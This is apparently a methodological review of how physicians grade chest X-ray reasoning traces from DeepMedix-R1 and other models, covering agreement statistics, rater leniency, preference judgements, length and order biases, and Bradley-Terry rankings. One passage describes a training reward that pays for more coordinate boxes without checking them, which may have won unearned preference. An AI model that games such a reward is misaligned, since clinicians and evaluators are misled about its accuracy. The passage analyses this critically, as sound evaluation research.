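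Relevance may still be possible to judge. The groups may have applied different rules, for example to true negative findings that don't affect the answer. There were also so few failures in group 2 that physicians would have had little chance to show agreement even if they had used the same rule.

The published agreement of 0.919 is slightly below the minimum of 0.9205. Giving one model more weight doesn't explain this, because the minimum is at least 0.9203 for each model. The agreement figure and the pass rates probably come from slightly different sets of labels. Some labels seem to be missing, since three of the four published completeness rates don't correspond to a whole number of traces out of 210.

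#### Completeness

On completeness, the two groups agreed almost as much as their pass rates allow. Group 2 failed about 26 of the 420 traces, and group 1 failed about 24 of those, compared with about eight expected by chance. The groups largely agreed about the worst traces, but group 1 also failed about 105 traces that group 2 accepted.

Most of this gap comes from leniency, a rater's tendency to pass more items than other raters do. Group 1 passed 69% of the traces and group 2 passed 94%. Group 2 seems to have counted coverage as completeness, while group 1 may have required more. The kappa of 0.23, though low, is nearly the maximum possible for two groups whose pass rates differ this much. The physicians already seem to rank the traces in a similar order, so the remedy is to agree on what "complete" means.

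#### Correctness and preference

Leniency explains much less of the disagreement about correctness. The groups' pass rates differ by only four percentage points, but group 2 passed about half of the steps that group 1 failed. Each group failed about a quarter of the steps on average, but both groups failed the same 13%, and at least one group failed 36%. A developer who removed only the steps that both groups failed would remove about a third as many as one who removed every step that either group failed.

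The groups also disagreed about which model was more often correct. Leniency alone can't explain this, because a more lenient group would have passed more steps from both models. Group 1 may have checked the coordinates in DeepMedix-R1's steps more carefully and found errors in the boxes, but this is less likely because group 1 also chose DeepMedix-R1 more often for grounded preference.

Each group preferred DeepMedix-R1 overall in about 74% of cases, but the two groups chose different models in about 61 of the 210 cases. Group 1 preferred Qwen2.5-VL-7B overall in 55 cases, and group 2 agreed in about 24 of them, compared with 14 expected by chance. Agreement was somewhat better for grounded preference. Group 1 chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 40 cases, and group 2 agreed in about 25 of them, compared with 11 expected by chance.

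A rough 95% interval for kappa is 0.21 to 0.53 for grounded preference and 0.08 to 0.40 for overall preference. The physicians agreed more often than chance would predict on both, but the sample doesn't show that one kind of preference is more reliable than the other.

Physicians agree about equally on correctness, completeness and grounded preference, with AC1 between 0.63 and 0.65. But AC1 doesn't show the direction of disagreement, which is almost always the same for completeness and mixed for correctness, so these two criteria need different remedies.

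### Agreement in other studies

Two studies of text-only models offer a comparison. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, had three senior orthopaedic surgeons grade the models' explanations of what might be causing patients' low back pain. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, had clinicians in Lausanne grade six models' translations, notes for patients, and suggestions for diagnosis and treatment.

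| Study | What physicians judged | How they judged it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Steps, traces and model pairs for chest X-rays | Yes-or-no labels and choices; two groups | Raw 0.71–0.92; recalculated kappa −0.04 to 0.38 |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V's reasoning on 34 image questions in internal medicine | Three grades for each section; two physicians | Kappa 0.47 for image description, 0.56 for knowledge, 0.70 for reasoning |
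| Zheng and colleagues | 5,763 steps from text-only traces with planted errors | Erroneous or not; two independent annotations | Raw 0.847; kappa 0.69 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,200 chest X-ray traces by radiologists and models | Four scales from 1 to 5; three radiologists | AC2 0.69–0.96; same grade or one point apart 45–98% |
| Liu and colleagues | 600 text-only traces about fertility treatment | Three scales from 1 to 5; two specialists | Same grade or one point apart 88–100% |
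| Ma and colleagues | Text-only explanations of low back pain | Five scales from 1 to 5; three surgeons | Intraclass correlation 0.76–0.95 |
| Xu and colleagues | Text-only suggestions for diagnosis and treatment | Scales from 1 to 5; three clinicians | AC1 0.60–0.89 for accuracy, safety and relevance of suggested tests |

The numbers in the last column are a poor basis for ranking these studies. Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69, much higher than any in the DeepMedix-R1 study, but their labels were also much more evenly divided. A raw agreement of 0.847 and a kappa of 0.69 imply chance agreement of about 0.51, so the physicians must have marked roughly half of the steps as erroneous. If both had marked only 10% of the steps as erroneous, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.15.

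The task was probably easier too. If both physicians saw a list of the planted errors, some of their agreement would come from accepting the same suggestions. They also judged only text, so they could not disagree about how to read an X-ray.

Jin and colleagues found that physicians agreed least about the image descriptions and most about the reasoning. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement comes from reading images, but with only 34 cases, the ranking is uncertain. The kappa for image descriptions was 0.47, and if raw agreement was about 75%, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.78.

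The same physicians had answered the questions themselves before they graded GPT-4V, and the kappa between their own answers was 0.52. They agreed more about the model's reasoning than about the diagnosis, which may be because they both had the journal's answer and explanation in front of them when they graded the reasoning. A shared answer key can raise agreement without making either physician better at reading the image. The physicians in the DeepMedix-R1 study also had an answer key.

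#### Graded scales

Agreement "within one point" is easy to achieve when raters use only the top of a scale. If two specialists gave only 4s and 5s, at random, they would always agree within one point. Liu and colleagues chose this measure over kappa, and their lowest result was 88%. Their GPT-4o judge, which gave almost every trace a 4, would also usually agree with the specialists on this measure, because a 4 is within one point of a 3, a 4 or a 5.

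The radiologists recruited by Sharma and colleagues used more of the scale. Sharma and colleagues describe the radiologists' agreement as high, but on at least one measure their grades were the same or one point apart only 45% of the time. In the later test of other models, that share ranged from 31% to 82%, and the agreement coefficient AC2 ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. AC2 can stay high when grades differ by two points because it counts such grades as partial agreement. A radiologist might easily have given a 5 to a trace that another graded 3.

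The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items vary. In the back-pain study, agreement was highest on "trust and satisfaction", at 0.94 and 0.95 for the two models, and much lower on groundedness, which here meant whether the case information supported the explanation, at 0.78 and 0.76. The mean groundedness grades were almost 4.9 out of 5 and hardly varied, while the trust grades varied widely. When nearly every explanation gets the same grade, small differences between raters make up a larger share of the total variation. The lower correlation for groundedness may therefore be due more to the similar grades across explanations than to disagreement among the surgeons.

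The correlation also depends on how many raters' grades are averaged. The average of three surgeons' grades is more stable than one surgeon's grade, so a correlation of 0.76 for the average corresponds to only about 0.51 for a single surgeon. A study needs to state which of the two it reports.

A low AC1 can also reflect real disagreement. Two clinicians in the study by Xu and colleagues graded simplified discharge notes for patients, and AC1 was low or negative for safety and for the removal of personal details. The researchers partly blame lopsided labels, but these raise AC1 by reducing its chance agreement. Chance agreement in the unweighted form never exceeds 0.5, so a negative value means that the clinicians gave the same grade less than half the time. Unless the researchers used a weighted form, the clinicians probably disagreed about whether some notes were safe.

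Similar totals don't show that physicians agree. If two physicians each flag 30 of 60 answers as dangerous, they may have flagged the same 30 or entirely different ones.

### When physicians disagree about the image

Physicians sometimes disagree about a model's reasoning because they read the image differently. Suppose a reasoning step consists only of the claim that a patient has pneumonia. Two physicians who judge the step by what they see on the X-ray will agree about it exactly when they agree about the pneumonia. Better grading instructions can't remove a disagreement about what the X-ray shows.

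The dataset by Sharma and colleagues shows how much this matters for different findings. At least two readers interpreted each of 22,712 X-rays, and the researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa for every category.

| Finding | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 |
| Oedema | 0.71 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Widened mediastinum or heart outline | 0.36 |
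| Pneumonia | 0.30 |

A pneumothorax often has a visible edge, whereas identifying pneumonia requires some interpretation. One radiologist may call a pale area pneumonia, and another may call it an opacity without naming a cause. The radiologists used cautious language in 78% of the traces that mentioned pneumonia, compared with 48% of those that mentioned pneumothorax. On a yes-or-no form, physicians have to turn that caution into a pass or a fail, and they may do so differently.

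A model's correctness score depends partly on which diseases are in the test. Physicians will probably agree more about traces on effusions and heart size than about traces on pneumonia, even if the traces are equally well written. Researchers could report agreement separately for each common finding, so that one average doesn't combine a kappa near 0.9 with one near 0.3.

More experienced readers agreed somewhat better, with Fleiss' kappa across all findings rising from 0.68 among second-year trainees to 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists. But experience probably won't remove the disagreement about pneumonia if the label itself is unclear.

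These figures may overstate how much independent readers agree, because the annotation platform let readers open the original report. On a separate test set of 300 X-rays, Sharma and colleagues report an average disagreement rate of 37.6% for pneumothorax, higher than the 32.7% for consolidation. This is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax unless the test set was unusually difficult or the rate covers only X-rays on which at least one reader raised the finding. The difference in agreement between pneumothorax and pneumonia is plausible, but its size is less certain than the two kappas suggest.

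Physicians also disagree about where to draw boxes. Across 56,248 pairs of readings, the area both readers marked, divided by the area at least one of them marked, averaged 0.60. The readers were marking where they looked and weren't asked to outline each finding exactly, so they might agree better on a task designed for that. Still, anyone who grades a model's boxes needs to allow for some difference between two competent physicians.

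### How to collect and report the labels

Before grading begins, physicians should label a few practice cases and discuss where they disagree. Liu and colleagues had their specialists score ten cases together to agree on how to apply the criteria. For chest X-ray traces, the practice cases should include situations the definitions leave open: a true negative finding that doesn't affect the answer, a step with one minor error, a trace that covers every area but describes one incorrectly, and a box on the wrong side. The researchers can then write down the rules the physicians adopt and leave the practice cases out of the results.

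This kind of calibration would probably have helped most with completeness in the DeepMedix-R1 study. But calibration can also lead physicians to agree on a poor rule, or on a wrong reading if a persuasive colleague argues for it.

After calibration, two physicians should label the same items without seeing each other's labels. If one physician instead checks another's work, she may accept a doubtful label that she wouldn't have chosen herself. Zheng and colleagues used checking for nearly all their review records, but measured agreement on 1,000 candidates that received an additional independent annotation. Double labelling a random subset is a reasonable compromise when physicians' time is short.

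Researchers can't measure agreement directly if no two clinicians grade the same item. For the translations in the Lausanne study, four clinicians graded separate sets of letters. Xu and colleagues calculated an agreement index from the spread of the clinicians' average grades. That index could reach its maximum even if the clinicians would have disagreed about every letter. It could also fall because one clinician happened to receive harder letters.

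When a type of failure is rare, a random sample may contain too few examples to test whether physicians can recognise it, as happened with irrelevant steps in the DeepMedix-R1 study. Researchers could add traces with known irrelevant steps and report agreement on them separately. They should exclude those traces from the model's score, which would otherwise depend on how many bad steps they added.

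For each criterion, a paper should report how many items both raters passed, both failed, only the first rater passed, and only the second rater passed. Readers can use those four numbers to calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and each rater's pass rate. Saying only that agreement was "high" could describe either the relevance labels or the completeness labels, even though they have different problems.

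#### Intervals that keep a case together

Agreement figures also need confidence intervals that account for the dependence between steps from the same case. If an X-ray is blurred, two physicians may disagree about every step in both models' traces. Treating those steps as independent makes the interval too narrow.

A simple remedy is to resample whole cases. With 210 cases, a program draws 210 at random with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the labels from each chosen case together and recalculates kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values gives an approximate 95% interval.

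The difference can be large. If *m* is the number of steps in each case and *r* is the correlation between their labels, the variance of an average grows by about

> 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With two traces of four steps each, *m* is 8. If the correlation *r* is 0.2, the variance is 2.4 times as large, and 1,680 steps provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. This is only an illustration, because the true correlation in the DeepMedix-R1 study is unknown. Resampling cases also doesn't show how much the result would change with other physicians, and two groups are too few to estimate that well.

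#### Separating leniency from quality

When several raters grade overlapping sets of traces, a statistical model can estimate leniency and quality together. A simple version is

> log odds that a rater passes a trace = quality of the trace + leniency of the rater

For completeness, group 1 gave DeepMedix-R1 a lead of 14 percentage points over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while group 2 gave it a lead of only three. But group 2 passed nearly everything, which left little room for a difference in percentages, so it is useful to compare the odds of a pass (the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure). The odds for DeepMedix-R1's traces were 2.0 times those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's in group 1 and 1.7 times in group 2. The two groups may therefore have seen an advantage of similar size but applied different standards for a pass.

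The correctness labels don't fit this simple statistical model. The same ratio is 0.73 in group 1 and 1.37 in group 2, so the groups favoured different language models. The statistical model would need a term for how each group rates each language model. That term wouldn't explain why the groups disagree, so researchers would still have to read the disputed steps.

#### Settling disagreements without erasing them

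Researchers often need one final label, so they bring in another physician or ask the raters to discuss their differences, a process called adjudication. To establish the correct diagnoses for their test, Ma and colleagues had two surgeons review the records independently. The surgeons then discussed every discrepancy and went back to the records if they still disagreed.

Before those discussions, kappa was 0.91 for whether the problem was musculoskeletal, 0.78 for the main diagnosis and 0.61 for the list of alternative diagnoses. These differences can't be seen in the final labels alone. Because the surgeons initially agreed less about the alternatives, a model's match with their list is a less certain measure of quality than its match with their decision about the type of problem.

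Agreement figures should come from the labels that physicians gave before adjudication, because discussion can bring agreement close to 100% however unclear the cases were. Studies should also keep the original labels available, even if the main analysis uses the final ones. Zheng and colleagues included the initial annotations, the results of the second review and the reasons for removing items in their public data. With the same information from the DeepMedix-R1 study, a reader could check whether the two groups disagreed mainly about steps with coordinates, steps about pneumonia, or steps that were only partly wrong.

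## Whether preference between models adds to the other criteria

The physicians in the DeepMedix-R1 study judged the two models' steps about equally correct, yet they preferred DeepMedix-R1's grounded descriptions in 77% of cases. If the 210 pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 83%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepMedix-R1's traces may have had a strength that the step labels don't record, or the physicians may have responded to something other than the reasoning, such as the models' final answers or the look of the text. Researchers can learn little from a preference score until they can tell these explanations apart.

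### The case for comparing two traces

Grading traces one at a time requires a physician to remember a standard and apply it consistently all day, while comparing two traces only requires her to look at both. The best medical evidence that comparison helps comes from studying images rather than reasoning. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists and a resident graded the quality of abdominal CT scans from 1 to 5, and also picked the better of two scans repeatedly until a program could rank all 50.

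The intraclass correlation for the readers' averaged judgements was higher with comparisons than with grades. It rose from 0.665 to 0.785 on a set of scans with large differences in quality, and from 0.276 to 0.562 on a set with smaller differences. More than 90% of the scans had a median grade of 3 or 4, so the grades hardly separated them. One reader gave nearly every scan a 4 but ranked the same scans in a similar order on two occasions.

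The confidence intervals overlap, and the comparisons took more work, since each reader made about 220 of them against 50 grades. The scans also differed mainly in noise, whereas two reasoning traces can differ in accuracy, coverage and clarity at once, which makes it harder to choose between them. In the DeepMedix-R1 study, physicians agreed no better on preference than on correctness.

A comparison can also pick up qualities that no rubric lists. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed language models and choose between the answers. One clinician preferred an answer because its instructions took account of whether the patient had psoriasis, which a rubric's designer could hardly have anticipated. Another wanted a brief answer and found one of the two "a bit unwieldy".

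Preferences also show how physicians weigh one fault against another. Suppose one trace covers every finding but gets a tube's position wrong by a centimetre, while the other is entirely correct but omits a small effusion. Separate labels for correctness and completeness record both faults, but a physician's choice between the traces shows which fault they consider worse.

### What a choice leaves out

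The weakness of preference is that it doesn't record the physician's reasons. Two physicians may choose the same trace, one for its accuracy and the other for its tidy layout, and their labels will be identical.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) argue that a choice between whole responses is too coarse for clinical feedback. Two descriptions of an X-ray may differ only in whether they place an opacity in the left or the right lung. The model needs to learn that this one word was wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, without any information about which words mattered.

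One study compared a DPO-trained model with two others by recording, for each of a set of correct chest X-ray reports, which model's training had most raised the probability of the medical words. DPO ranked first on only 14% of the reports. The study's own method, which changes only the clinically wrong words in a response and rewards only those changes, ranked first on 59%. It also beat DPO by about five points on average across tests of question answering and report writing.

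Finer feedback probably doesn't account for all of that gain, because the method also uses altered images and an extra term that stabilises training. Mask-DPO, another method that rewards only the words that differ, did better than DPO on one of the two models trained and worse on the other. The training pairs were also constructed, not chosen by physicians. The argument is still sound for anyone who wants to repair the losing model, but a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better has less need to know which word decided each choice.

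A preference also doesn't show whether either trace was any good. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both choices and scores from clinicians. Scores ran from −2 to +2, with negative scores marking a clinically meaningful failure. Of 1,226 answers about electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), 86.9% failed on accuracy. If clinicians compared these answers in pairs, and each answer appeared equally often, both answers failed in at least about 74% of the pairs, though clinicians could still prefer one of them.

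Forcing raters to choose also hides near-ties. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), a radiologist compared chest X-ray reports from a model before and after extra training. The radiologist preferred the newer version in 33 of 100 cases and the older one in 7, and called the other 60 ties. If a form had forced a choice and the radiologist had split the ties evenly, the newer model would have won 63 to 37. The training made no visible difference in most cases and a clear one in some, but the forced-choice result would suggest a modest general advantage.

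### What clinicians' choices follow

The study by Elhassan and colleagues is the largest test of whether clinicians' preferences track medical quality. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which. Of these comparisons, 5,168 had the scores and text features needed to analyze the clinicians' choices.

They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, noting that in 39.0% of comparisons the chosen answer scored no higher for accuracy than the rejected one. But it scored lower in only 2.1% of comparisons, and nearly all the rest of that 39.0% were ties. Clinicians who gave the two answers different accuracy scores chose the higher-scoring one about 97% of the time. The equivalent figure for harmlessness is 93%. The same clinician gave the scores and made the choice, and may have adjusted one to fit the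 other. Even so, these clinicians seldom chose against their own view of accuracy. The accuracy scores were often tied, so the choice had to depend on something else.

The researchers tried to predict each choice between two answers from the differences between them. They measured success with a statistic that is 0 when the predictions are no better than a coin toss and 1 when they are perfect.

| Differences used to predict the choice | Statistic | Average probability given to the actual choice |
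|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing to answer, or referring the patient onward | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

(The last column is a conversion of the published statistic, using a geometric average.)

Elhassan and colleagues report that "surface" features, which they define as length, clarity and completeness, explain preference slightly better than safety does. This result depends on counting completeness as a surface feature. The DeepMedix-R1 scheme treats it as a central measure of reasoning, and a physician who rejects an answer because it leaves out a drug interaction has a substantive reason for doing so.

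The combined figure matters more for deciding whether to collect preferences. A few scores and text length predicted most choices well, so qualities outside the listed criteria could explain only a limited share of them. Researchers who already use a good set of criteria may therefore learn little more by asking which answer is better. Preferences may add more when the form has fewer criteria, as with the DeepMedix-R1 form, which had no label for clarity.

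#### Length and formatting

Preferred answers tend to be longer. On MedArena, the median length was 4,386 characters for winning answers and 3,804 for losing ones. Winning answers were also longer in the data of Elhassan and colleagues, although clinicians failed 49.6% of long answers for accuracy, compared with 24.1% of short ones. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no correlation (0.01). Length may not cause the errors, since difficult cases probably call for longer answers and also produce more errors, but the preference for long answers did not indicate accuracy in these data.

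The MedArena results suggest that length may matter mainly because it is associated with other features of an answer. Wu and colleagues analysed 1,571 choices by 357 clinicians among 12 models, and found no clear effect of length after adjusting for several features of style at once. Bold text helped an answer and lists hurt it, but the models' ratings hardly changed after the adjustment (the correlation was 0.96). Clinicians explained 153 of their choices, mentioning depth and detail in about a third of the explanations and accuracy in about a fifth. More detailed answers are usually longer, and clinicians may have good reason to prefer them.

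Style affected the rankings more in a study of the general public than in MedArena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on a French website that compares language models. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were both associated with winning, and adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more. Part of the difference from MedArena may come from the number of models, since a small change in score moves a model more ranks when many models have similar scores.

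Replacing physicians with LLM judges doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared article summaries, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. Across those pairs, the winning summary was on average 13 or 14 words longer than the losing one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in one set of medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for its position and the model that wrote it.

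#### Preferences split by quality

Asking for a separate preference on each quality removes some of the ambiguity. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on clinical guidelines and had two physicians compare its reasoning with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.0. The physicians didn't know which model was which, the order was random, and they could call a tie. They made 40 comparisons on 30 text-only cases.

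| Quality | MedGuideX preferred | GPT-5.0 preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Validity of the reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Fidelity to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Conciseness | 17 | 16 | 7 |

A single overall preference would have identified only the winner. Separate preferences for each criterion show that MedGuideX's advantage was mostly in coverage, and that the physicians saw no difference in fidelity to the evidence half the time. The even result for conciseness also suggests that MedGuideX didn't win on completeness by padding.

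Shen and colleagues used only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so the physicians could not rate one model higher just for reaching the right diagnosis. However, the researchers report that the selection of cases favoured MedGuideX's reasoning. The size of its lead is therefore unreliable, but the contrast between the four qualities is still informative.

### Why physicians may have preferred DeepMedix-R1

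Averaging may explain part of the DeepMedix-R1 puzzle. A model that gets all four steps right in three cases out of four, and all four wrong in the remaining case, scores 75% for correctness. So does a model that gets three steps out of four right in every case. But a physician who simply counts errors will prefer the first model in 75% of cases. DeepMedix-R1 could have won this way if its false steps were concentrated in fewer traces. The published averages can't show whether this happened, but the labels for each case would.

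Correctness may not have been the main influence on preference. Group 1 physicians judged Qwen's steps more correct, but they preferred DeepMedix-R1's grounded descriptions more often than group 2 did.

#### Completeness and the final answer

A simple calculation shows how much the other labels could explain. Suppose physicians always chose the model with the better label when the labels differed, and tossed a coin when they were the same. DeepMedix-R1's expected share of the choices would be

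> 0.5 + (DeepMedix-R1's rate − Qwen's rate) / 2

The completeness rates come from each group's own labels. The same calculation works for the final answers shown on the form. Zhu and colleagues report accuracies that average about 69% for DeepMedix-R1 and 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the reasoning prompt across the two sets of questions in XrayBench.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from completeness alone | 57% | 51% |
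| Expected from final answers alone (questions only) | 67% | 67% |
| Actual grounded preference | 81% | 73% |
| Actual overall preference | 74% | 75% |

Completeness explains little of the preference, at least when graded yes or no. Physicians may have noticed degrees of completeness that this grading didn't record, particularly in group 2, which marked nearly every trace complete.

The final answers could account for much more of DeepMedix-R1's lead in overall preference. If physicians usually preferred the model that answered correctly, that alone would produce about two thirds of its lead over an even split. The estimate is rough because the accuracies include partial credit and the 210 cases also include report writing. Still, the overall preference may largely repeat the accuracy results. That would be a reasonable result of instructing physicians to consider how far the reasoning led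 towards the correct answer.

#### Specific descriptions and boxes

Final answers don't fully explain the grounded preference, especially in group 1. One benign explanation is that DeepMedix-R1 describes the image more specifically. "The lungs are clear" and "neither lower corner of the lungs is blunted" each earn a 1 for correctness if true, but the second includes where to look. A model that makes more specific claims and is right just as often has improved, and grounded preference is the only one of the five criteria designed to measure that improvement.

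The other explanation is that the physicians responded to the coordinates themselves. DeepMedix-R1's training included a reward for writing them, which Zhu and colleagues print as

> grounding reward = max(0.05 × number of coordinates + penalty, 0.15)

The penalty is −0.2 if a coordinate lies outside the image, and otherwise 0. As printed, the formula gives a trace with no coordinates 0.15, the same as a trace with three, and the reward then rises without limit as coordinates are added. The researchers probably meant "min", which would give a trace nothing without coordinates, 0.05 for one and 0.15 for three or more. On either reading, the model can earn more by writing more coordinates, and nothing checks whether a box contains the finding.

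The training method compares five responses to the same question and rewards each according to how far it is above or below their average, relative to their spread. When all five give the right answer in the right format, only the coordinates separate them, so the coordinate term matters even though it looks small when a correct answer is worth up to 1.35 and the right format 0.1. The model had also learned to write boxes earlier, from about 3,900 examples of reasoning with coordinates. The traces about the two tubes and the ribs each contain six boxes.

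The definition of grounded preference includes detailed description, so the researchers had trained the model towards a feature that the raters were looking for. That is fine if physicians want boxes and the boxes are right. But some of the published boxes are on the wrong side of the chest, and a physician who didn't check them may have credited the model with precision it lacked.

Qwen's traces may have contained boxes too, because the printed reasoning prompt includes an instruction to give them in the same format. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often Qwen included them. They give the lengths of the finished reports but not of the traces, so trace length may also have affected the physicians' preferences. If the physicians recognised DeepMedix-R1 by its stock phrases, they may have favoured it because it was the new model.

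#### Which analysis would decide

The researchers could test most of these explanations with the labels they already have. For each pair, they would calculate how the two traces differ on each feature and fit

> log odds of preferring DeepMedix-R1 = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × (difference in correctness) + *b*<sub>2</sub> × (difference in completeness) + *b*<sub>3</sub> × (difference in final answers) + *b*<sub>4</sub> × (difference in length) + *b*<sub>5</sub> × (difference in number of boxes)

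Each *b* measures how strongly a feature was associated with the physicians' choice when the other features were equal. The constant *a* is the preference for DeepMedix-R1 when two traces match on all the listed features. If *a* is near zero, those features account for the physicians' overall preference for the model. If *a* is large, the physicians were responding to something else, which could be a real strength or recognition of the model.

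This analysis fails if DeepMedix-R1 nearly always wrote more boxes than Qwen, because there would be too few pairs to separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the model. To separate them experimentally, one group of physicians would compare the original traces, and another would compare the same traces without coordinates or the phrase "specifically in". If the preference for DeepMedix-R1 fell from 77% in the first group to near 50% in the second, the boxes produced the preference. A third group could see DeepMedix-R1's traces with the boxes moved to the wrong places. If physicians preferred these traces as often as the originals, they were rewarding the presence of boxes without checking their locations.

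### Turning choices into scores

With only two models, the share of wins is all the summary a study needs. With more models, some pairs may never meet, or may meet on harder cases, so researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength and assumes that

> chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

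Suppose physicians prefer model A to model B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 67%. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results, since 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75 and 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. They also imply that physicians will prefer A to C in 6/7, or 86%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two directly. If physicians do compare them and prefer A only 60% of the time, no set of strengths fits all three results. The usual method then picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. A poor fit suggests that the physicians' choices don't follow a single scale of quality, perhaps because C does something well that A doesn't.

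The predicted preferences depend only on the ratios between the models' strengths, so strengths of 60, 20 and 10 give the same predictions as 6, 2 and 1. The scores therefore can't show whether the top-ranked model is excellent or just the least bad.

Researchers can extend the statistical model to adjust for style, as Wu and colleagues did for MedArena. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, its odds are 3 to 1. If A's answers are longer and the extra length alone doubles its odds, then A's odds at equal length are 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of winning. The adjustment is fair only if length is irrelevant to quality. When A's answer is longer because it mentions a finding that B's omits, the adjustment removes credit that A earned.

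#### An order effect in Report Arena

Zhu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model for Report Arena, in which an LLM judge compared finished chest X-ray reports from ten models. The judge made about 6,000 comparisons and had to pick a winner each time. DeepMedix-R1 ranked first and LLaVA-Rad, a model built for chest X-ray reports, ranked second. When the judge compared these two, the result depended heavily on which report was shown first.

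| Report listed first | DeepMedix-R1 wins | LLaVA-Rad wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedix-R1 | 40% | 60% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 73% | 27% |

DeepMedix-R1 won 40% of its comparisons with LLaVA-Rad when its report was listed first, and LLaVA-Rad won 27% when its own was first. Without an order effect, the two rates would add up to 100%, apart from chance, but they add up to 67%. Each model lost most comparisons when listed first and won most when listed second. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each ordering of each pair had about 67 of them, and the 33-point shortfall would be about four standard errors.

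Moving DeepMedix-R1's report from first to second place multiplied its odds of winning by four. Averaged over both positions, it won about 57% of the time, so the judge probably still preferred it, but this preference was much smaller than the effect of position. The printed Bradley-Terry formula has no term for order, so the ranking would have penalised any model that the program happened to list first more often.

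These results show how large an order effect can be, but they come from an LLM judge reading reports and don't establish that order affects physicians reading traces in the same way. A study can measure the effect only if it records which trace came first.

### How to collect preferences

A distinctive layout can identify a model even after its name is removed. Sharma and colleagues put all their traces into one format before the blinded comparison. Researchers studying grounded traces could also draw every box on the image in the same style.

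A program should then choose at random which trace appears first. With enough cases, this stops an order effect from favouring one model, though the effect still adds noise. To measure the effect, researchers can show each pair in both orders, either to different physicians or to the same physician some weeks apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, LLM judges compared every pair in both orders, but physicians' time is expensive, so a study with physicians may have to show only a random subset of pairs both ways.

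The form should offer four answers, as MedArena does: the first trace, the second trace, a tie, and both unacceptable. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a more clinical version for comparing a model's report with the original radiologist's. Its grades distinguish a report that only captures more findings from one that would lead to correct patient management when the other would not. A separate grade is for cases where neither would. Physicians can apply these definitions more consistently than a general idea of "better".

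Another option is to grade both traces and work out the preference from the grades. For *CRIMSON* (2026), three chest radiologists graded two candidate reports for each of 100 cases from 1 to 5. A pair graded 5 and 4 gives the same preference as a pair graded 2 and 1, but the grades also show that the first pair is better. But two traces with the same grade produce a tie even if the radiologist could have said which was better. Researchers could ask for a direct choice in those cases only.

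Physicians should give their grounded preference before their overall preference, because someone who has called one trace better overall may be reluctant to say that the other described the image better. But physicians who start with the details may give them too much weight in the overall choice, so it would be sensible to reverse the order of the questions for a random part of the sample. It would also help to have some physicians give only preferences and others only step labels, because a physician who gives both may base the preference on a count of the labels or choose labels that justify the preference.

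Each choice between models needs a stated reason. On MedArena, where reasons are optional, clinicians gave one for fewer than 10% of their choices, and those who did may not be typical. A short checklist, with items such as false finding, missing finding, misplaced box, better argument and clearer writing, would take a few seconds to complete. It would also show whether "more detailed" meant more useful detail or just more text.

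Instructions can warn raters about known biases. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to compare reasoning about chest images, instructs the judge not to prefer a trace for being longer or appearing more detailed. The guidelines in *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) tell raters not to judge only by the final answer, and ask for separate choices, with ties allowed, on clarity, clinical soundness, safety and how natural the reasoning sounds in the local clinical setting. Warnings may not remove these biases, so researchers should still record length and test for its effect.

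When several physicians judge each pair, a paper should report how the votes split. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports that three or more experts preferred the AI system's chest X-ray report over a radiologist's in 30% of cases. A threshold like this does not distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous vote.

#### What the raters should see

The hardest decision is whether to show physicians the reference answer and the models' final answers. Physicians need the reference to give an overall preference, but they don't need the final answers, which may influence them strongly.

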